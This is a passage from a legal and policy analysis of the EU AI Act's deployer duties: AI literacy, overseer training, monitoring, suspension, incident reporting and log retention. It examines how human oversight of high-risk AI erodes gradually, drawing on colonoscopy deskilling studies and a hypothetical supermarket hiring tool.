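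The European Commission had proposed going further in November 2025, by moving the duty from organisations to the EU and national authorities, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, objected in January 2026 in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They recommended that providers and deployers keep a duty to ensure literacy among their staff, and that any new public duty to promote literacy add to this duty rather than replace it. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) reports their reasoning that literacy is essential for awareness of risks and for compliance.

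The final text is a compromise. Organisations still have a duty of their own, as the two bodies wanted, but it no longer requires them to ensure AI literacy. The Commission and the member states must support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The argument about burden is persuasive for a bakery whose staff use a chatbot to write posters, but much weaker for a large employer whose recruiters filter thousands of applicants with AI. The legislators could have kept Article 4's firmer wording for high-risk systems, but they relaxed it for everyone.

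### What overseers must still have

The amendment changes Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26, so overseers must still have the necessary training once the high-risk rules apply. The sentence about not guaranteeing any level of AI literacy begins with "This obligation", so it limits only Article 4, and the supermarket chain could not use it to excuse an untrained overseer.

However, Article 26(2) covers only a small group. Article 4 is the only provision that supports training for a store manager who picks from a shortlist but has no role in overseeing the tool. Until December 2027, the same is true for the recruiters who check the rankings.

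Both provisions also leave open the harder problem of deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. A course can teach a recruiter how the tool works and where it tends to fail. But to notice that the tool has wrongly ranked someone 140th, she must also be able to judge an application herself, and she keeps that ability by using it. If she relies on the tool for most judgments, she loses that practice. Deskilling lowers *d* in the formula for the override rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch, and it can do so even if everyone remembers the course perfectly.

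Employers seldom measure how well recruiters judge applications unaided. Hospitals do measure unaided performance in one common examination, so researchers can look for deskilling there.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so clinics use the rate to judge doctors' performance. AI tools now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

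*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors' detection without AI changed after an AI tool was introduced. Four Polish centres introduced the tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers used existing records to compare examinations without AI from roughly three months before the introduction with those from three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

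The main comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The researchers also reported results for 734 examinations with the AI on.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
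| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The table also shows how easily a manager could miss such a fall. A manager who compared only the examinations done after the AI was introduced would see that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3% and conclude that it was working well. Only the earlier rate of 28.4%, from before the AI was introduced, suggests that the doctors had become worse without it, and that even with it they were doing no better than they once did alone. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance. NASA's reviewers lost sight of the O-ring problem in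 a similar way, by judging each flight against the last one.

### What else could explain the fall

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The waiting-list patients may differ from earlier patients in ways the records do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, although the count excludes the screening work that had stopped, so their total workload may not have risen as sharply.

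Knowing how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would help settle this, but the researchers had no record of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important omission because inspection time can strongly affect detection. She also suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after the statistical adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

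The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, the latter a change small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers (eight against six), though these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

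Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. To rule out a general change over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. But that argument also counts against three months of AI having eroded those skills. It fits better with their own explanation, that doctors who rely on a tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without it. A doctor who has stopped looking as hard may recover quickly once someone points it out, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

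### Norway and Japan

Two later publications cast doubt on how widely the Polish result applies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a substitute for the adenoma detection rate that needs no laboratory result.

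The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The tool helped the less experienced group while it was on, but once the researchers allowed for which doctor performed each examination, that group's final rate was much the same as its first. The experienced group was not measurably better or worse afterwards either.

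For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is fairly strong evidence against a lasting effect as large as the Polish one. An odds ratio of 1 would mean their chance of finding a polyp had not changed. The Norwegian estimate is 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the Polish estimate is 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so a small decline would be compatible with both. The evidence on beginners is thinner, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

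Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might disappear once people stop using the tool. That would do little to reassure a deployer, whose staff normally keep using the system.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) observed one centre for three years, with AI installed in half the examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors kept working both with and without AI, but their detection without it did not decline, and those who had started with high rates improved. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the tool.

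The Japanese results also started a dispute about what doctors focus on while using the tool. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without the AI, and suggested that it distracts them with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the totals were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Because growths of that size are hard to overlook, the team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot rule out distraction.

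*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Three of the Polish researchers described that study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about their work. These studies suggest that the supermarket chain's experienced staff may get worse without noticing, and that the chain would need a measurement from before the tool arrived to find out. They don't justify telling the chain that its recruiters will lose a fifth of their ability within three months.

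### Training people not to over-rely

Several experiments suggest that using an AI tool changes how people pay attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Outside medicine, Zhou mentions a 2025 preprint on essay writing in which scalp electrodes recorded the lowest brain activity in people who used ChatGPT. These experiments concern attention during a task and do not show a permanent loss of ability. Training might correct the habit they describe.

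The evidence that training corrects it is more tentative. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers write that two kinds of technique might help. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. Nudging changes how a tool's advice is presented. They cite Kunar and Watson (2023), who report that telling people in a suitable way that computer-aided detection is fallible helps them find cancers. Kunar also co-authored the Polish study. But the researchers add that few studies have tested such effects on outcomes that matter to patients, and they do not say how long any benefit lasts.

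How long a warning's effect lasts matters a great deal for a literacy duty. An on-screen reminder, if it works at all, works each time the overseer sees it, whereas a warning in an introductory course has to stay effective through months of experience in which the tool is usually right. All the doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' trial received standard training on the tool beforehand, so the trial cannot show whether that training protected them.

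In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular practice instead of relying on a course. The letter, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argues that some loss of practice is harmless. If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people can focus on other parts, as they did after calculators arrived. The loss becomes dangerous only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The letter recommends that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off and audit performance with and without AI separately. It also calls for training to include AI literacy, citing the AI Act's duties.

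If the tool does improve detection, patients examined on days when staff practise without AI lose that benefit. Simulation avoids this. For recruiters the drawback is small. The chain could hide the rankings for 20 applications each month, ask the recruiters to rank them unaided, and compare the results with those from before it bought the tool. The proposal is sensible, but van de Sande and colleagues offer no trial showing that such practice preserves skill, or how much of it would be enough.

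Doctors have begun to include the upkeep of skill in their own standards. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers maintaining competence as well as acquiring it. Zhou's unit at Stanford has a programme that reports each doctor's detection rate and inspection time, and works to improve the performance of those with low rates. Unlike a certificate of attendance, these reports show how doctors perform at work.

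### Supplying knowledge, maintaining skill

Article 4 requires less than this. On paper the duty is ongoing, since organisations must support the development of literacy for as long as they use AI, and recital 8 refers to lifelong learning. In practice, a deployer that runs one good course and gives new staff the slides has a reasonable case that it has complied, and the 2026 wording makes that case easier to defend.

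Article 4's main strength against the gradual erosion of oversight is that it is wholly about people. But it covers only their understanding of AI, and a doctor can understand a detection tool thoroughly while her own ability to spot adenomas declines. The word "skills" in the definition of AI literacy might extend to judging the tool's output, but hardly to doing the whole job without it. Article 26(2) goes further for people who oversee high-risk systems. The competence it requires includes knowing the work itself, and on the better reading that requirement is ongoing.

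EU law requires airport security screeners to retrain and retake tests at set intervals. Articles 4 and 26(2) contain no comparable requirement, so deployers have no fixed date by which they must find out whether skill has been lost. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, an advisory body, must adopt recommendations on literacy, including common objectives, to support the Commission and the member states. It could recommend a yearly refresher or a regular exercise without AI, which would give conscientious deployers something to follow, but the recommendations would not bind them.

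Neither article requires a deployer to send an authority its training records or any measure of skill. An inspector who asked the supermarket chain about AI literacy would probably receive a list of courses and attendance dates. To learn whether the recruiters can still rank applicants without the tool, she would need test results from before its introduction and from this year, and the chain has no duty to produce either.

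## Monitoring, suspension and incident reports

Article 26(5) requires deployers, for as long as they use a high-risk system, to monitor it, pass information to the provider, suspend use if the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. A deployer can learn whether human oversight has weakened only if someone collects figures during use, and this duty is the most likely to produce them. Whether it helps against the erosion of oversight depends mainly on what the deployer has to monitor.

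### Monitoring and informing the provider

The article, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions for the supermarket chain's ranking tool give its expected accuracy for shop-floor jobs and include a warning that scanned CVs reduce it, the chain has to watch whether the tool performs as described and whether scanned CVs are becoming more common.

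The deployer also informs the provider, "where relevant", in accordance with Article 72, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers are an obvious source of this data, because a provider rarely sees what a recruiter does with a ranking. The requirements include effective human oversight, so a provider has good reason to ask its customers how often they override the tool and how long their reviews take. But Article 72 does not require it to ask for these figures, and a provider that sees the override rate fall may simply conclude that its customers are satisfied.

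Providers set out how they will collect data in a post-market monitoring plan. The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The European Union's 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Legislators said they wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. A binding template could have required every provider to ask about override rates. The voluntary template can still recommend this, but providers may ignore it, and it is due only three months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

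### When a deployer must suspend use

A deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may result in the system "presenting a risk". It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay.

SpringLex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems* reproduces the Act's general definition of risk, which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's *Article 79* text adds that an AI system presents a risk if it is a "product presenting a risk" under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and the risk is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That term covers products that could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for their intended purpose or under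 foreseeable conditions of use. The Act therefore allows some risk but sets no numerical limit.

Weaker oversight can increase risk in this sense even if the software stays the same. The ranking tool makes 80 errors per 1,000 applicants. If recruiters used to catch 60 of them and now catch only 20, an applicant's chance of an uncorrected error triples from 2% to 6%, while the severity of each error stays the same.

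The suspension duty refers to risks from using the system *in accordance with* the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to read every application and they have stopped doing so, the risk comes from departing from the instructions. The chain then breaches Article 26(1), but on a literal reading it does not have to suspend the tool or tell the authority. If the instructions require only review by a qualified person, a cursory review may still comply with them, and the suspension duty can apply. A court might well reject the literal reading, because it would let a deployer escape the duty by breaking the instructions.

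A deployer also has reason to hesitate to report a risk that its own staffing has caused. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements and obligations. These include the deployer's duty to assign competent and supported overseers, so a report could lead to an inspection of the deployer. If the authority finds a breach, it must give the responsible company at most 15 working days to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal and recall are better remedies for a defective product than for an overworked review team.

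In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a stop button achieves little without institutions around it. Perez separates the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to stop it, the evidence that justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts. Article 26(5) gives deployers a clear duty to stop, but its only standard for evidence is the phrase "reason to consider", and it does not specify when use may resume.

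Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms. Hiring errors are closer to the first group. The figures cover only incidents that someone noticed and recorded, so they are a poor guide to gradual erosion of oversight that nobody reports.

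Many deployers may not have decided what would make them suspend an AI system. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant, describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. When he asks for the threshold for suspension or the route for escalating a problem, "the room often goes quiet". The sample is small, Sharma sells such assessments, and he wrote before the amendment postponed the rules. A missing threshold matters more as oversight weakens. A chain that has cut its recruiters from five to one can no longer process applications without the tool, so suspension would disrupt its hiring far more than in the first month.

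### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes, directly or indirectly, one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
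- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third outcome is the most relevant to a hiring tool. It would include rankings that discriminate against women in breach of EU equal-treatment law.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer, with the necessary adjustments. Police and other law enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

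Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must then report to the authority as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

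This procedure assigns the investigation to the provider, which knows the software. That makes sense when the software has failed. But if the software worked as usual and the recruiters had stopped reading applications, the provider has no authority over their workload and may know little about it.

The Commission published its draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are all faults in the system, but the draft also covers indirect causes, including foreseeable misuse, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A misclassification that causes harm because nobody reviewed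 it could therefore be reportable, and weak oversight would appear in the report as one of the causes, although weak oversight that leads to no harm is not a serious incident.

### Does monitoring extend to the overseers?

If the instructions do not mention override rates, review times or staffing, it is doubtful whether a deployer has to monitor them. The duty is to monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", and a recruiter is not part of the system. Most of the items Article 13(3) requires in the instructions describe a product, such as its purpose, accuracy, hardware needs and expected lifetime, and none mentions how long a review should take or how many people should do it. Article 26(2) deals with overseers separately, which suggests that the legislators did not expect the monitoring duty to cover them as well. A deployer that faces a fine should also be able to tell from the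 text what it has to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues read the duty as passive observation, so they would presumably favour this narrow view.

The argument in favour relies on other items in the same list. In the European Commission's text, point (d) requires the instructions to include the human oversight measures, so a deployer that monitors on the basis of the instructions as a whole must monitor whether those measures are working. Point (b)(iii) requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. Over-reliance on a ranking is clearly foreseeable, since Article 14 mentions automation bias. Article 13 therefore arguably requires the provider to describe this risk in the instructions, which would give the deployer something to monitor in its own staff's behaviour. Article 13(1) also ties the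 system's transparency to the deployer's ability to meet its obligations, including the obligation to assign effective overseers.

The broader reading is more convincing for any oversight measure that the instructions describe. It would be strange if a deployer had to follow a measure under Article 26(1) but could ignore, when monitoring, whether anyone still followed it. But this reading cannot supply a measure that the instructions omit, because the duty is tied to their content. How much the supermarket chain must monitor therefore depends on how its provider writes them:

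| Oversight measure in the instructions | What the chain would have to monitor |
|---|---|
| "A qualified person should review the output." | Whether a qualified person still reviews it |
| Recruiters open every application before they reject it. | The share of rejected applications that recruiters opened |
| Recruiters record each override, and the employer investigates if the rate halves. | The override rate, compared with an earlier one |

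The first of these instructions, to have a qualified person review the output, is the easiest to write and provides the least protection, because a recruiter who clicks through 200 rankings in an hour still meets it.

European Commission guidelines could settle part of this question. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among its plans for 2026. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* still described them as a future addition. The guidelines could explain that monitoring includes the oversight measures and suggest figures to track. They would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

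### Why gradual erosion rarely leads to a report

The duties to suspend and report depend on someone noticing a problem, and when oversight erodes gradually, there is no obvious moment to notice it. Suppose recruiters spend ten minutes on each application at launch and 5% less time each month after that. Review time never falls by more than 30 seconds in a month, but after two years it is just under three minutes. A manager who investigates when review time has fallen by a fifth will never do so if they compare each month with the one before, but will do so in the fifth month if they compare it with the launch figure.

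People inside an organisation tend to compare current practice with the recent past. This is how NASA came to accept O-ring damage that its original standard would have ruled out. In the supermarket chain, each monthly report would show a review process much like the previous month's, so nobody would have "reason to consider" that the tool had begun to present a risk.

The two triggers in Article 26(5) set slightly different standards. A deployer must report a serious incident that it has "identified", which implies that somebody recognised it. Having "reason to consider" that there may be a risk is arguably a more objective test. If the chain's own records show that review times have fallen by 70%, an authority could argue that the chain had reason to suspect a risk even if no manager drew that conclusion. This argument works only where the records exist, so a deployer that measures less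 is less exposed to it.

The harm is also hard to see in individual cases. Discrimination, for example, becomes visible only when someone adds up the errors and finds that they fall mainly on one group. This may require data on ethnicity or disability, which employers normally may not process. The European Union's 2026 amendment partly removed this obstacle. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include limited access and later deletion. It does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

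### Interpreting the override rate

The override rate is the most obvious figure for a deployer to track, because many systems can record it automatically. A fall in the rate may mean that recruiters have become less careful or that the tool has improved, but it may also mean that recruiters have learned to stop overturning correct rankings. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the correct rankings at launch, this adds about 18 overrides per 1,000 applications to the 60 errors they catch, for a rate of 7.8%. Once they stop making these mistakes, the rate falls to 6% even though oversight has improved.

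A steady override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the tool at first misjudges 80 of 1,000 applicants and recruiters catch 60 of the errors. Two years later, after the chain has extended the tool to warehouse jobs, it misjudges 240 of 1,000, and the recruiters, now less attentive, still catch 60. The override rate is 6% both times, but missed errors have risen from 20 to 180.

Independent re-review of a random sample can distinguish between these explanations, provided the second recruiter sees neither the ranking nor the first recruiter's decision. The most informative sample is drawn from applications where the first recruiter accepted the ranking, because these include the missed errors. At launch, a sample of 200 accepted rankings would have contained about four errors. If the override rate has since fallen from 6% to 2% because recruiters now catch 20 errors instead of 60, a sample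 of the same size should contain about 12. If the rate has fallen because the tool now misjudges only 27 applicants and recruiters still catch 20 of those, the sample should contain one or two. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

At ten minutes per application, such a sample takes about 33 hours of work, which a large employer could manage once or twice a year. Competent recruiters disagree about who is a good candidate, so the second opinion is an imperfect standard. The chain could reduce this problem by having two people review the sample and counting only clear errors that both find. The re-reviewers may also grow careless. Planting applications with known errors in the normal workload avoids disagreement about the right answer, although someone has to prepare convincing examples.

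Deployers can also check whether the tool has changed. Article 13(3) requires the instructions to describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the original conformity assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. If the override rate drops in the week after an update, a better tool is a plausible explanation. If it declines steadily through a year without updates, a change in the recruiters' behaviour is a more likely cause, though a change in the applicants could have the same effect.

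Article 26(5) does not require re-review or any other method of interpreting override rates. Even a provider that asks for these rates in its instructions may leave out the check needed to make sense of them.

### Banks and other financial institutions

If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets its monitoring duty as a deployer by complying with those governance rules. The legislators evidently wanted to spare banks two sets of controls. Relying on the financial rules helps prevent oversight drift only if they cover how well people check the AI system.

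The general rules hardly do so. Article 74 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have clear lines of responsibility, effective processes for managing risk and adequate internal controls. A bank could apply these requirements to the people who review credit scores, but the article does not mention these reviewers.

Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation provides a check on human judgement that has no equivalent in the AI Act. It covers only the rating models that some banks use to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override the model and who is responsible for each override. They must then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including for each person responsible. Because this analysis examines only overrides, it would not directly reveal model errors that staff let through. It is also unclear whether Article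 172 counts as one of the governance rules that replace the AI Act's monitoring duty.

The special rule is also broad because it depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is, regardless of how it uses the system. As the rule is worded, a bank that ranks job applicants with the same tool as the supermarket chain would meet its monitoring duty by following financial governance rules, even though those rules have little to do with hiring.

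The replacement applies to "the monitoring obligation", so banks still appear to have the duties to suspend use and report incidents. But where sector rules such as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (the EU's law on IT risk in finance) already require equivalent reports, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This is the most important category for credit scoring because it would include discriminatory lending.

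### Monitoring against the four questions

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system for as long as it is running, and the duties to suspend its use and report can arise at any point in that time. In this respect, Article 26(5) is better suited to countering drift than a duty that ends at launch.

The duty to monitor a high-risk system covers the people overseeing it only through the provider's instructions for use. A supermarket chain that uses an AI hiring tool may have to track whether its recruiters still open applications if those instructions are detailed. If they are vague, the chain can comply by monitoring the tool's accuracy for years without knowing how long recruiters take to review an application.

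The Act relies on events to trigger a review of oversight and sets no review date, though the provider's instructions may include one. Such triggers work best for sudden failures. A tool that starts rejecting every applicant over 50 will probably attract attention within days, but if a review team spends slightly less time on each application every month, there may never be an event that anyone recognises.

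Deployers report to the market surveillance authority only when there is a risk or a serious incident. Routine monitoring results stay inside the organisation, apart from what the deployer passes to the provider, and Article 26(5) does not require a written record of them. The authority therefore cannot tell from a lack of reports whether a deployer is monitoring carefully and finding no risk or has stopped monitoring.

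## Keeping logs for six months

To check whether a deployer still monitors its system carefully, an authority can ask for the logs, which are records the system generates automatically while it runs. Article 12 of the AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must be able to record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Logs can reveal weakening oversight only if they contain some information about the overseers and go back far enough to compare current oversight with oversight at the start.

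### What a log has to contain

Article 12 is a design requirement, so it binds the provider. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose);
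- the provider's monitoring after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5).

For most systems the article gives no further detail, and the provider works out which events are relevant. A non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), describes a log as a file about the system's behaviour and performance, with information such as its inputs, predictions and errors. An entry for the supermarket chain's ranking tool might give the time, application number, software version and rank. Someone could use such entries to check whether the tool has begun to rank differently, but not whether a recruiter opened the application.

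Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under the two-person check. A 2022 draft of the Act, quoted in a proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, justified special logging rules for these systems on the grounds that their errors can lead to biased results and discrimination. A ranking tool can also discriminate, but its log need not identify anyone who reviewed a ranking.

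Even for a face match, the minimum log requirements for the human check cover only who did it. They don't cover how long the checkers looked, their reasons or whether they confirmed the match.

### Does Article 12 already require more?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share a high-risk task. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between the two, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises, and that a list of inputs and outputs doesn't capture them. The paper proposes a minimum set of further entries, including transfers of authority, when someone exercised oversight, who owned the final decision, and any difference between the system's declared role and its role in practice. In the supermarket chain, that last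 entry could show that a tool bought to advise recruiters had started deciding who was rejected.

Article 12 gives this argument some support. If recruiters' fading attention can make the system riskier, signs of it are relevant to identifying a risk. But the article requires logging in order to trace the system's "functioning", which does not obviously include what recruiters do. The legislators also expressly required logs to name the human checkers for one kind of system, and they probably would not have needed to if the general rule already covered this. A provider that logs only inputs, outputs and errors therefore probably complies.

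### What the draft standards would add

Technical standards could fill the gap. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting several for the Act. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers logging in its first part, which concentrates on the machine. For the purposes of Article 12, the May 2026 draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or provider should be able to verify that the system still conforms to the version sold and stays within its intended purpose. The draft's examples of events are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing resources, security status and data quality. None of these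 would change if a recruiter stopped reading applications. However, a note to the definition of "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log that nobody opened an application before the rejection went out, though the note does not require this.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging to which the CEN draft refers, comes closer to recording what the overseer does. It gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and lists human oversight as a trigger for logging, alongside normal operation and automated monitoring. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, the draft would have systems log details of errors and how the system handled them, times, components and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A deployer could use such entries to count each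 person's overrides. VDE's summary does not mention the overseer's reasons or the time spent on a review.

Logging interventions also leaves out most of what overseers do. A recruiter may accept a ranking without triggering an entry, so the log can look the same whether she read for ten minutes or didn't consider the ranking at all. Timestamps help if the system records both when she opened the application and when she confirmed the result. The interval is then an upper limit on her reading time, since she may have left the page open while doing something else.

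The third part of the CEN framework deals with human oversight. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on retrospective review, testing for automation bias and the review of oversight assignments. Its clauses on the independence of reviewers and the documentation of their work appear under remote biometric identification, the same division as in Article 12. According to DIN, the public enquiry on the draft closed in October 2026.

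The logging standards are not final either. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO/IEC text had reached the final-draft stage and the CEN text only the enquiry stage. Publication is planned for mid-2027, a few months before the high-risk rules start to apply. The CEN standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it would do more to improve what a system records than to make a deployer read the records.

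### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19 gives providers the same duty for logs under their own control.

If the supermarket chain runs the ranking tool on its own servers, it holds the logs. If its recruiters use the tool through a browser, the provider probably holds them, and the chain may see only a dashboard. The Act does not define control, so it is unclear whether a contractual right to download the logs counts as control. Article 21(2), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lets an authority demand the provider's logs by a reasoned request. Article 26 has no equivalent rule on deployers' logs, only a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

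Deployers that keep logs may also be unable to produce them. In Sharma's readiness assessments, most mid-sized companies had a retention policy, but they often could not prove that it covered the AI system in question or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs.

Six months is a minimum, and the appropriate period may be longer. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected never learns of it, so discriminatory rankings could qualify. It is debatable, though, whether a missed job is irreversible. A provider can set a longer period in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires,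 so the period may differ. An employer with no such guidance has an obvious reason to choose six months, because it is the only figure the article gives for keeping logs.

Providers, by contrast, must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. An inspector who visits in the fourth year could read how the provider designed the system for human oversight, but might find only six months of records from its use.

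### The case for deleting logs

The logs of a hiring tool contain personal data about applicants and, if they include user IDs, about recruiters. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep data that identify people only as long as its purposes require. The AI Act leaves this rule in place. Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, allows two special rules on data, for correcting bias and for supervised testing, but neither covers keeping logs. AESIA therefore advises organisations to delete logs securely after an adequate period. Article 26(6) also allows data protection law to set a period shorter than six months.

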